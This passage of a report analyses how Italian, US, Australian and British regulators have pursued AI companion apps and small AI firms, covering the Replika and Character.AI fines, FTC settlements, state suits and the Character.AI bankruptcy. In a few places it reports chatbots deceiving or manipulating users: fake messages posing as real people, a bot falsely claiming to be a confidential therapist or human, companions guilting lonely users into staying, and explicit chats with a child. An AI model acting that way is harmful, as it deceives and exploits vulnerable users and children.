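- make people it had turned away wait before they could enter a new birth date;
- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data;
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, which could include analyzing their language;
- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

In July Luka wrote that it had met all six.

Adults in Italy lost access to their companions for at least 20 weeks. That February, Luka also switched off sexual role-play for users in other countries, and many wrote online that they were grieving for a partner. Luka later restored the feature for existing users. It isn't clear how much the Italian order had to do with its removal.

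### Three breaches, and a question left out

The Garante sent Luka formal charges on February 27, 2024, more than a year after the urgent order. The charges concerned Replika as it stood on February 2, 2023, so Luka's later improvements couldn't undo the breaches. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. On April 10, 2025, the Garante found three sets of breaches. It announced a €5 million fine the following month in its press release *AI* (2025).

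Luka's first breach was failing to identify a lawful basis for each use of people's data. In its privacy notice, Luka said only that it used data when this was necessary for the service, the user had consented, or the law otherwise allowed it. Users couldn't tell which reason applied to which use, and the notice gave no basis for using data to develop the language model.

Luka later sent the Garante a risk assessment that did separate the two main uses. It cited Luka's contract with the user as the basis for running the chats, and "legitimate interest" as the basis for developing the model. Legitimate interest lets a company use data for its own purposes if the user's rights don't outweigh them. But the assessment was undated, so it did not show that Luka had identified these bases before February 2023. The Garante found only that Luka had failed to identify a lawful basis. It did not decide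 whether either basis in the assessment was valid, so it did not rule that Luka had none.

The second breach concerned the privacy notice. It was only in English and didn't say how long Luka kept data. It told children under 13 not to use the service but didn't say that the service was for adults only. It also gave users the false impression that software was making important decisions about them.

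The third breach was the missing age check. Luka said its mobile app had an age gate before the order, but the Garante found that registration asked only for name, email address and gender. Replika didn't block users even when they made it obvious they were minors.

On this point, the Garante started from Luka's claim that Replika was for adults. It reasoned that a service for adults doesn't need children's data, so by letting children in, Luka had collected more data than it needed. Europe still has no common standard for age checks, but the Garante held that this didn't excuse Luka's lack of age checks. The same claim led the Garante to drop its charges about children's consent, because Luka wasn't offering the service to children.

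The urgent order in 2023 had also cited the GDPR's article on sensitive data. Luka replied that users shared such information spontaneously, and that this counted as explicit consent. That argument is weak, because a man who tells his companion about his depression hasn't thereby agreed to any particular use of what he said. The 2024 charges didn't include the article, so the Garante never ruled on the argument, though this may be the most important privacy question for a firm that sells a romantic companion.

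### The birth date anyone could edit

By the time the Garante made its decision in April 2025, its staff had tested Replika's new age checks and found several faults:

- A child who had registered with a false birth date could change it to the true one in the profile settings and go on using the app.
- The 24-hour wait didn't work in a private browser window. Someone whom the age gate had just turned away could register with another email address, even one that didn't exist.
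- Replika asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unmistakably that they were under 18. Other clear signs of a young user had no effect.

The testers could flag a reply as inappropriate, but they couldn't find out whether flagging did anything. The privacy notice had improved, but it still appeared only in English and didn't say how long Luka kept data. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these problems and 60 days to report what it had done.

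Users could still edit their birth date more than two years after the urgent order, though this should have been easy to fix. When the Garante drew up its charges in 2024, it noted that Luka had age checks by then, but only testing could show how well they worked.

Luka has challenged the decision in court, and a note on the Garante's website still described the case as pending in May 2026. The published decision omits the reasoning behind the €5 million figure, so it doesn't show other app makers how the Garante calculates a fine.

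The Garante opened a second inquiry in May 2025, into how Luka trained its model. It asked what kinds of personal data Luka had used, how the company had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymized the data. This inquiry could settle whether Luka's claimed lawful bases were valid. The Garante doesn't appear to have announced a result.

### Character.AI's much smaller fine

The Garante fined Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, €158,000 on July 3, 2026, almost 20 months after opening the case (Digital Policy Alert, *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures*, 2026).

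Some of the grounds resemble those in the Replika case. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the Garante found a deficient privacy notice, weak safeguards for minors and problems with age checks. The company had also been late to assess the risks to users' data and to appoint a representative in the EU.

Character.AI had an age gate that was supposed to stop anyone under 16 in Europe from registering. *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* (Mancino, 2026) reports that when the Garante tested it in April 2025, an Italian user who gave his age as 15 was able to register. Mancino treats this as an example of how easily people get past a check that relies on their word, but the user got in without lying, since the age he gave should have kept him out.

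Help Consumatori's *Intelligenza artificiale, il Garante privacy sanziona Character.AI* (2026) reports that Character.AI must make its age checks work, stop children it has turned away from registering again, and make minors' profiles private by default. The company had 120 days to report back, so the deadline would have fallen around the beginning of November. It had filed for bankruptcy protection a few weeks before that.

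Luka's fine was about 32 times as large as the Character.AI fine, although Character.AI is one of the most popular companion services in the world. The Garante did not explain the amount in its announcement of the Character.AI fine, as Help Consumatori and Radiocor report it. Some difference makes sense, because the GDPR requires authorities to consider how serious a breach was and how far the company cooperated. Luka had no age check on the relevant date, and it ignored the charges. Character Technologies made changes during the investigation, and the articles it breached don't include the one on lawful basis. The GDPR also requires fines to be proportionate, so a company's finances can matter.

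None of this explains why the ratio is 32 rather than 3 or 100. The ten-person firm couldn't learn much from these two decisions about what a missing age check might cost it in Italy.

### How an Irish office undid a €15 million fine

The OpenAI case depended on the GDPR's one-stop shop, a rule for companies that handle people's data in several EU countries. If such a company has its main or only European establishment in one country, that country's authority leads and consults the others. If it has no European establishment, each national authority can act within its own territory.

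OpenAI had no European establishment when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Garante blocked the service in Italy on March 30, 2023, and sent OpenAI formal charges on January 26, 2024. Twenty days later, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The Garante continued its case, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media.

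The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that OpenAI had completed before the Irish authority took over. It had passed on only those it thought were continuing. A judge in Rome rejected this distinction on March 18, 2026, and annulled the whole decision.

The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), relies heavily on a 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators. Under that opinion, if a company creates its main European establishment before an authority has made its final decision, the case moves to the new lead authority. The Garante pointed out that the opinion concerns "mainly" continuing breaches, but the judge replied that "mainly" doesn't mean "only". She also saw a logical problem in the Garante's approach, because a court would have to study the merits of a case to identify the kind of breach before it knew which authority had the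 power to decide it.

The judge didn't need to consider OpenAI's nine other grounds for annulling the fine, so the judgment doesn't clear OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. The Garante hadn't decided whether to appeal when the judgment came out, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It is unclear whether it has appealed since.

Luka had tried a similar argument in May 2023, when it told the Garante that its only European establishment was in the Netherlands, where employees made decisions about its product and language models. That would have put the Dutch authority in charge. But Luka didn't name a Dutch company or send registration papers, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. Without a name, the Garante couldn't ask its Dutch counterpart to check. It concluded that Luka hadn't shown it had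 a European establishment, and kept the case. EDPB's *AI* (2025), a summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, accordingly lists it as a national case.

Character Technologies apparently had no European establishment either, because the duty to appoint an EU representative applies only to companies without one.

| | Replika | ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Block, February 2023 | Block, March 2023 | Investigation, November 2024 |
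| Fine | €5 million, April 2025 | €15 million, November 2024 | €158,000, July 2026 |
| Time from first step to fine | 26 months | 19 months | 20 months |
| European establishment | Claimed but not shown | Ireland, recognized February 2024 | Apparently none |
| Outcome in court | Challenge pending in May 2026 | Annulled, March 2026 | No ruling known |

If other courts follow the Rome judgment, a company can move a case to another country after one authority has done nearly all the work. To do this, the company needs a European office that makes the real decisions about how it uses personal data, not just a mailing address. This is easier for a large company like OpenAI, which could hire people to make those decisions, than for an American firm of ten people, which would have to move much of its operation to Europe.

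Luka probably can't benefit from the judgment unless it proves to a court that it already had a genuine Dutch establishment by April 10, 2025, the date of the Garante's final decision.

A small firm based in the EU automatically benefits from the one-stop shop. Rudolf Fancsiki's two-person company in Romania would normally answer to the Romanian authority, even if most of its users were Italian. The Garante could take part in the case but couldn't ordinarily impose its own fine on the company.

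Challenging a fine can also be expensive. While OpenAI's case was pending, the court suspended its fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million. A ten-person firm might struggle to get a guarantee for even a tenth of that amount.

### Clearview AI and the limits of reach

Even if a data-protection authority keeps its case, it still has to collect the fine. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police a tool to search them. Garante Privacy's *Press Room*, an English-language list of its main announcements, records a €20 million fine against Clearview in March 2022 and a ban on using Italians' biometric data. Greece and France each fined the company €20 million that year. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview hadn't complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million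 in 2024.

These fines total almost €96 million. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, saying that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. The Dutch authority had already said it was considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

European authorities struggle to collect fines from Clearview mainly because it has no office or significant assets in Europe for them to seize, and American courts don't ordinarily collect fines for foreign governments. Clearview also doesn't depend on European customers, so it can keep selling its tool to American police while ignoring every authority in the EU.

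Unlike Clearview, Luka sells subscriptions to Europeans. The Garante's block cut the company off from its Italian customers, and Luka worked for months to get them back. An authority therefore has more power over a companion app than over Clearview, but that power depends on how much the app maker wants the market. A small American firm with 50 Italian subscribers could ignore a fine or close their accounts.

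Under the one-stop shop, a company that opens a European office deals with one lead authority, but it also puts staff, contracts and bank accounts where European authorities can reach them. If Luka had a substantial Dutch office, as it claimed, European authorities would find it easier to collect a fine from it than from Clearview.

### How large are these fines by European standards?

Luka's fine is the 74th largest of 3,051 in Europe and the 16th largest of 543 in Italy, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database run by the law firm CMS. About 98% of the European fines on record are no larger than Luka's.

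GDPR fines since 2018 total more than €7.1 billion, according to Global Law Experts, which cites the same tracker. The average across 3,051 fines is about €2.3 million. Luka's fine is only about twice that but is among the largest 3%, so a small number of huge fines must account for most of the total. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 makes up about a sixth of it.

The tracker lists each company's country and industry but not its number of employees or revenue, so it can't show how often regulators fine small firms or how much those firms pay. Someone could work this out from business registers, but nobody seems to have published the result.

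Being small doesn't protect a business from data-protection fines. In one case from a dataset on Hugging Face, the Spanish authority fined a landlord €3,000 for using video surveillance in rental apartments without a sufficient legal basis, then reduced the fine to €1,800. One case can't show how common such fines are. The landlord was also easy to reach because the apartments were in Spain, whereas the owner of a companion app may be in another country and may never have given users a real name.

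### Blocks work faster than fines

The Garante has had its quickest successes with orders to stop. ChatGPT was back in Italy by April 28, 2023, less than a month after the Garante blocked it. By then, according to an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum, OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training. In January 2021, the Garante restricted TikTok's use of data after a girl died in Palermo. By May, TikTok had removed more than 500,000 accounts belonging to Italian children under 13.

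Such orders can also come soon after a problem appears. The Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek for information on January 28, 2025, and blocked its chatbot two days later. That October it ordered an immediate stop to Clothoff, a nudification app. These orders still need someone to carry them out. Luka and OpenAI blocked Italian users themselves, but an anonymous operator might ignore the order.

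The judge in Rome noted that the GDPR lets any national authority take provisional measures for up to three months when it urgently needs to protect people, even if another country's authority has the lead. After the judgment, the Garante could therefore still block a Romanian companion app temporarily, but the Romanian authority would then have to take over.

The Garante doesn't always use this power. It found in April 2025 that a self-declared 15-year-old could register on Character.AI, but didn't issue its decision for another 15 months. A block could have kept Italian children off the service in the meantime. It would also have cut off many adults, which may be one reason the Garante held back.

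Fines have been much slower and more vulnerable to being overturned. The Cross-Border Data Forum article's subtitle, "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", is accurate for ChatGPT but not for generative AI as a whole. At the time of the Rome judgment, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch. But Luka's fine concerns the same months and had not been overturned when the article came out. Luka's challenge is still pending, so even that decision doesn't give other app makers settled law to follow.

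In the same month as the OpenAI judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon in a case that didn't concern AI. The court mostly agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the authority hadn't properly considered fault and proportionality before setting the fine.

The article distinguishes between interventions that improve one company's conduct and formal decisions that clarify the rules for everyone else. Ireland's authority has been fairly good at the first. It persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts for almost a year, and it went to court to make X stop using such posts to train Grok. A small app maker learns little from either case. The Replika decision is more useful because the Garante explains in detail what was wrong with the privacy notice and the age check, though a court may still annul the decision.

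For the ten-person firm, the main risk in Italy is a sudden block. This gives it a good reason to fix obvious faults before anyone complains, if it has enough Italian customers to care and thinks the Garante might notice it. Replika and Character.AI were both famous by the time the Garante acted, and there is no evidence in the record that it looks for apps with 400 users.

### No ruling on emotional harm

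The Garante's decision mentions foreign press reports of self-harm connected with the Replika chatbot, including cases that had reached the courts. But the Garante used these reports only to judge how serious the breaches were. It didn't investigate whether Replika had contributed to anyone's injury, and didn't find that it had.

The first two breaches, the unidentified lawful basis and the poor privacy notice, could have occurred in a recipe app. The third does relate to what Replika says to its users, since the Garante worried about children receiving sexual content and other replies unsuited to their age. Even so, the remedy was to keep children off the app. Apart from a better privacy notice, the decision does nothing for a lonely adult whose companion makes him feel guilty about going to bed.

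The Character.AI decision comes slightly closer because it penalizes the company for assessing risks too late, and those risks can include dependence. But the Garante's announcement mentions only that the assessment was late, so it gives no guidance on what such an assessment should cover.

The second Replika inquiry could have more effect on how companions behave. Luka refines its model partly with users' ratings of replies, such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and training on such ratings can make a model more flattering. If the Garante decided that Luka needed users' consent for this, it would restrict one way companions become more appealing, without having to decide whether an appealing companion is harmful.

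## Consumer-protection enforcement against small AI firms

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR and no national data-protection authority like Italy's, so it has to rely on consumer-protection law to police much of the same conduct. The FTC enforces it nationally, and state attorneys general enforce their own states' versions. The FTC has won orders against many small technology firms, but it doesn't appear to have brought a case against the maker of a companion chatbot.

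### Seven cases and what the firms paid

The table shows FTC cases against three AI or robot-toy firms, two anonymous messaging apps and two online mental-health services. The time runs from the earliest conduct in the case, or the product's launch, to the settlement announcement. These cases are examples, not a random sample. The mental-health services, BetterHelp and Cerebral, were much larger than a typical app maker, but they handled the same kind of private information as a companion app.

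| Company | Main allegation | Time | Ordered | To be paid | Main conduct terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air AI | False promises of earnings and refunds | About 3 years or more | $18 million | $50,000 | No selling of business opportunities |
| DoNotPay | False claim that its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | About 3 years | $193,000 | $193,000 | No claims to match a professional without evidence |
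| BetterHelp | Gave clients' data to advertisers after promising privacy | About 6 years | $7.8 million | $7.8 million | No sharing of health data for advertising |
| Cerebral | Gave patients' data to advertisers, made cancelling hard | About 4½ years | $15.1 million | $7.1 million | No use of health data for most advertising |
| Apitor | Let another company collect children's locations | Start date not announced | $500,000 | Nothing | Parental consent, deletion of data |
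| NGL | Fake messages, false safety claims, children's data | Up to 3 years | $5 million | $5 million | No users under 18 |
| Sendit | Much the same as NGL | No settlement by March 2026 | – | – | – |

Even the quickest of these cases may have taken nearly three years. Companion apps are short-lived, so some will make their money and close before an investigation ends.

### Why Air AI owes $18 million and pays $50,000

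Air AI sold small businesses coaching and a "conversational AI" that would supposedly replace their customer-service staff. The FTC alleged in its complaint that customers lost roughly $19 million, according to CFO Dive. In 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with an $18 million judgment, most of which it said it would suspend because the company and its operators couldn't pay. They will pay $50,000, about 0.3% of the judgment. If the agency divides that money in proportion to losses, a customer who lost $10,000 will get about $26.

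To get a judgment suspended, a defendant gives the FTC sworn statements about its finances. If the agency accepts that the defendant can't pay, the order still states the full amount, but the FTC agrees to collect only part of it, or none. The defendant must pay the rest if it lied in those statements.

Apitor, which makes robot toys in China, will pay none of its $500,000 penalty on these terms. Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids* explains that the company will never have to pay if its statements about its finances were true. It would owe nothing even if its next toy sold well. The threat of the full penalty discourages defendants from hiding money, but it can't help customers when a defendant has none.

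The FTC does better at getting refunds to consumers when the company has a steady income. Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, agreed in March 2025 to pay $17 million over misleading claims and subscriptions that were hard to cancel. In October 2026 the agency was sending Cleo's customers more than $15.8 million, according to *FTC Returns More Than $15.8 Million to Consumers Misled* (2026). NGL's users have waited longer. They had until April 2026, 21 months after the settlement, to claim refunds, and *$4.5M NGL Labs Settlement Ends FTC Case Over Alleged Fake Messages* gives no date for the payments.

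A well-known company can also run out of money. Investors valued Cerebral at $4.8 billion in late 2021. Less than three years later, the FTC suspended $8 million of Cerebral's $10 million penalty because the company couldn't pay, although it still had to fund about $5.1 million in refunds.

### Orders that follow the owner

An order can also restrict a firm's business, which can cost the firm more than the payment. NGL marketed its anonymous messaging app as a "safe space for teens", and its executives told employees to recruit popular high-school students. The order bans NGL from offering the app to anyone under 18. NGL must also add an age gate and delete personal data unless the user says they are over 13 or a parent agrees. Losing the teenagers it had targeted probably cost NGL more than the $5 million it paid.

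The owner of a small app can easily close one company and open another under a new name, so the FTC often names owners as defendants. The FTC's complaint against Air AI named three owners, and the order binds the company's operators as well as the company. NGL's order makes two co-founders, Raj Vir and Joao Figueiredo, responsible for the payment along with the company. In the Sendit case, the Justice Department sued the company and Hunter Rice, its founder and chief executive.

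To make an owner pay personally, the FTC ordinarily has to show that he took part in the deception or could have controlled it, and knew about it or recklessly ignored it. This is much easier to prove in a ten-person firm, where the founder may have written the false privacy promise himself, than in a company with thousands of employees. Owners of small firms are therefore more exposed to personal liability than executives of large ones, even though the firms themselves may have little money.

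An order also exposes a company to much harsher penalties for a second offense. A first violation of Section 5 generally brings no fine, but a company that breaks one of the agency's own orders can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Someone who defies a court order can go to jail for contempt.

But an order restricts only the conduct it describes. Air AI's owners cannot sell business opportunities or make false claims about anything else they sell, but the terms the FTC announced would not stop them from launching an honestly advertised AI girlfriend app. Apitor's order will be hard to enforce in China if the company decides it can do without American customers.

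### What the FTC accused them of

Sorting the same seven cases by legal theory groups them differently. NGL and Sendit appear more than once because the FTC made several kinds of allegation against each.

| Theory | Cases | How the ten-person firm could face a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | Air AI, DoNotPay, NGL, Sendit | Advertise its companion as a therapist without evidence |
| Misuse of data | BetterHelp, Cerebral | Promise private chats, then tell advertisers who is lonely |
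| Children's data | Apitor, NGL, Sendit | Keep a user's chats without a parent's consent after he says he is 11 |
| Harmful design | NGL, in part | Market a sexual companion to schoolchildren |

False claims are usually the simplest to prove, because the FTC can compare an advertisement with the facts. Christopher Mufarrige, who heads the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gave an example in a speech (Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*). Workado advertised a tool that it said could recognize AI writing with 98.3% accuracy. In the company's own tests, the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing, which is close to chance. Workado paid nothing, but it had to stop making such claims without evidence.

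Vasani reported for The Verge that DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 over its claims that the service could draft valid legal documents. The FTC said DoNotPay hadn't tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Few companion apps could show that they perform as well as a therapist.

The health-data cases are the most relevant to companion apps. BetterHelp told people seeking therapy that it would keep their information private, then shared some of it with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. Cerebral passed on data about nearly 3.2 million people. It also mailed postcards without envelopes, so anyone who handled them could see that the recipient was a patient. A companion app that did the same would probably face a strong case.

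Mufarrige now sounds more cautious about privacy promises in general. He argues that privacy often matters less to buyers than price or function, so a false claim about it may be less likely to affect what they buy, in which case it may not count as deception under the FTC's test. He makes an exception for products that advertise privacy as a core feature. That would probably cover Seewa AI's promise of private chats, but it might not cover a firm that mentions privacy only in its terms of service.

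In the children's cases, the maximum penalty is a poor guide to what a small firm will pay. According to Today's General Counsel's *FTC Targets Sendit For COPPA Violations and Misleading Billing Practices*, the FTC says more than 116,000 Sendit users had told the app they were under 13. COPPA, the children's privacy law, allows penalties of over $50,000 per violation, so the theoretical maximum would be more than $5.8 billion if a court counted one violation for each child. The FTC says Apitor broke the same law by letting the Chinese developer of a software component collect children's precise locations, but Apitor will pay nothing.

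The government sued Sendit in September 2025, and the company contested the case instead of settling. MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026) reports that Sendit asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had copied allegations from its complaint against NGL without facts to show that Sendit sent fake messages. Mufarrige said in March 2026 that the case was still in litigation.

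### The nearest thing to a case about what a companion says

NGL is the only case in the table that comes close to addressing harmful design. The FTC alleged that NGL acted unfairly by marketing anonymous messaging to children and teenagers when it knew about the danger of cyberbullying. Andrew Ferguson, now the agency's chairman, supported the case but wrote separately that the law doesn't forbid every anonymous messaging app for teenagers.

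The agency has challenged manipulative design elsewhere, but in a case about spending. It alleged that the video game Genshin Impact unfairly obscured how much real money children were spending, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* (2026). The game's developers agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes, which contain random prizes, to children under 16 without a parent's consent.

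In 2022, after the app failed to attract much interest, NGL also began sending its users machine-written messages such as "are you straight?" and "I know what you did." It then offered to reveal the sender for up to $9.99 a week, but paying customers got only useless hints. According to the complaint, one consumer said that a friend had attempted suicide because of the app.

A companion's "I miss you" email can serve the same purpose by bringing a user back to an app that sells subscriptions. But the FTC objected to NGL's messages because they appeared to come from real people, and an app that clearly labels its girlfriend as software doesn't deceive users in this way. An app is more vulnerable to the same objection if its bot claims to be "fully flesh and blood", as one on Nastia did.

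None of the seven cases concerns whether an openly artificial companion may plead with a lonely man to stay up and talk, or how a chatbot responds to someone who mentions suicide. The FTC has dealt with companion chatbots through its study of seven large companies. Mufarrige presents the study as a way to learn about the technology "without depressing innovation in AI".

### Why the FTC cancelled the Rytr order

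The Rytr case began as an attempt to hold a company responsible for what its tool could do. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that Rytr's writing service generated customer reviews containing specific details that users hadn't supplied and that could be made up. Some users produced thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from selling a review-writing service for 20 years.

In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside on its own initiative. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agency appears to have done this only once or twice in the previous two decades. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation, because the service had lawful uses and nobody had shown that a false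 review written with it had appeared online.

According to the law firm Skadden, the FTC has since continued to pursue companies that lie about their AI products, but it appears to have largely stopped bringing cases over what the products can do. In August, for example, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service they called "active listening".

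The Rytr decision is less of an obstacle to a case against a companion app than it may seem. Rytr's customers would have done the deceiving, so the FTC had to connect the company with what other people might do. A companion app communicates with the user directly, so if it tells a user to keep their relationship secret, the harm doesn't depend on what a third party does.

The other half of the decision is more troublesome. The FTC also said that the complaint hadn't shown a likely injury or accounted for the benefits of AI, and a case about emotional dependence would have to do both. The agency would have a much easier time bringing a case over sexual messages sent to a child than over an adult who spends too many evenings with an AI companion.

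According to Mufarrige, the FTC can still act against a company that supplies an inherently unfair or deceptive product, and a tool sold only to make fake nudes has no obvious lawful use that would outweigh the harm. The Take It Down Act also requires platforms that host people's posts to remove intimate images when victims ask, but this does little about a site that makes the images and sends them privately to whoever ordered them.

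### Replika and PolyBuzz

In January 2025 three organizations filed a 67-page complaint asking the FTC to consider some of the questions its own cases don't address. According to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026), they accuse Replika's maker, Luka, of using fake testimonials and manipulative prompts to upgrade. They also object to design choices that take advantage of users' vulnerabilities.

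The FTC can easily pursue fake testimonials, but the design allegations are much harder to pursue. The agency doesn't have to act on a complaint from the public, and nearly two years later it doesn't appear to have brought a case against Luka. Luka also isn't one of the seven companies in the FTC's study.

A new private suit could bring a court closer to examining the conversations themselves. In December 2026 a California mother sued Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, the company behind PolyBuzz. She says her nine-year-old daughter found the app through a YouTube advertisement and downloaded it without seeing an age warning (Barmann, 2026, *Google Sued By Mother After Daughter Gets Lured, Via Algorithm*). She alleges that the chatbot then had explicit conversations with the girl. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (2026) reports that the suit claims negligence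 and product liability and cites California's new chatbot law.

That law, SB 243, gives her a right to sue that federal consumer law doesn't. But Cloud Whale may argue that it didn't know the girl was a minor, so the law's limits on sexual content didn't apply. The negligence claim could avoid this problem, since reasonable care might require a company to find out whether a user is a minor.

### Forty attorneys general and a bankrupt chatbot company

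State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC on chatbots. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker and its founders. Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots* calls it the first state suit against an AI chatbot company. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a Character.AI character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

Other states investigated for longer without suing. Several began after a wrongful-death suit in 2024 and found possible violations involving children's exposure to sexual content, self-harm and false claims about safety. They tried to negotiate terms with the company but couldn't agree before it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, so two years of work by several states had placed no binding limits on the product. Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued by then, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI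 Bankruptcy* (2026).

The bankruptcy gave the states another way to ask for such limits. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court what they wanted from any buyer. Their conditions include:

- age checks that don't rely only on a birth date the user types in;
- limits on open-ended chats with minors;
- removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- safeguards for users in crisis;
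- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale.

Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that nothing requires the company to keep these restrictions, so a buyer could lift them.

The states' notice quotes a chatbot, which is rare in the cases against smaller companies. Researchers from two consumer groups tested a Character.AI bot that posed as a therapist, and it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). This still fits the old theory of false claims, because the bot wasn't a therapist and couldn't keep the promise. The states therefore don't need to prove that it harmed anyone emotionally.

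By early December the states had some results. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court had ordered an independent expert to review any sale of users' data, and that 42 attorneys general had objected to the proposed sale. On December 2 the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The deal excludes the accounts and data of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

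Leaving out minors' data is an improvement, but it works only if the company knows which users are minors. By March 2025, about 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21.6 million US accounts were registered with an age under 18. The states say the company didn't check ages adequately from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded many other children as adults. Those children's chats could still go to the buyer.

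Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from seeking an order about a company's conduct, but it does stop the state from collecting a penalty outside the bankruptcy process. Kentucky could therefore still get restrictions on the chatbot even if it never receives any money, though it might have to seek them from the new owner.

The states' suits against OpenAI also rely on consumer-protection law, and all are at an early stage. The eight attorneys general who sued in October followed a method that had already worked against Meta. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. That is 12,500 times what the ten-person firm earns in a year. Settlements this large give states a strong reason to assign their lawyers to the largest companies first.

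### Services that withdrew from Australia and Britain

Australia and Britain have online-safety regulators that can act against a service for what it shows users, without proving that anyone lied. In September 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner formally warned a British company whose nudification sites drew about 100,000 Australian visits a month. Students had used the sites to make fake nudes of classmates. The company faced a possible fine of up to A$49.5 million but doesn't appear to have paid anything. It blocked Australians from its sites in November.

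In October 2025, the commissioner also sent legal notices to four companion services, including Character.AI, Chai and Nomi, requiring them to explain how they protected children. The notices reached smaller firms that the FTC had left out of its study, though they weren't fines.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech £50,000 in November 2025 because its nudification site lacked proper age checks, and another £5,000 because the company hadn't answered a request for information. The site had become unavailable to British visitors by then, and it is unclear whether the company paid. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating a companion service called Joi, also over age checks for sexual content. At that time, a companion chatbot could fall outside Britain's online-safety law if it talked only to its own user, didn't search the web and couldn't produce pornography.

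San Francisco's city attorney got a similar result under American consumer law. He sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024. By the following June, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

An operator with no local staff can easily comply by blocking users in the country. It loses some customers but can keep doing business elsewhere. A block only partly protects against nudification, because a boy in Sydney can get around it with software that hides his location, and a stranger in another country can still undress a photograph of an Australian girl. It works better against a companion app, because the person kept out is usually the one at risk.

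## Who can pay for the harm, and what rules cost small firms

Character.AI has millions of users, but selling it may not raise enough to pay its debts. It owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy protection, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid for the platform includes $24.7 million in cash. Disney has bid another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's technology. If the court approves both deals, they will bring in $44.7 million in cash, some of which will go to the bankruptcy lawyers.

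Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Anyone the app harmed before the sale would then generally have to seek money from what is left of the old company, not from the buyer. Lawsuits were only part of the company's financial trouble. It spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8 to $9 million a month, according to figures from the chief executive's court declaration reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

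Investors once valued Character.AI at $1 billion. A ten-person firm has far less money to compensate the people it harms, and lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. This is bad for victims, and it also affects how careful the firm is before anyone gets hurt.

### A firm can't lose more than it has

The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A business with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because it loses everything either way.

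Suppose a firm spends x on safeguards, and p(x) is the chance of an accident after that spending. The accident would cause harm L, and the firm has assets y. For society, the best amount of spending is the one that minimizes

x + p(x)L.

If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, and cares only about its average costs, it minimizes

x + p(x)y

whenever y is less than L. The smaller its assets, the less it gains from preventing an accident.

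Say the ten-person firm that sells a girlfriend app has $500,000 in assets, and there is a 5% chance that the app will cause $10 million of harm next year. For $100,000, the firm could add a real age check, a crisis protocol and regular testing, which would cut the chance to 1%. (The numbers are invented, and 5% is probably far too high for most apps.)

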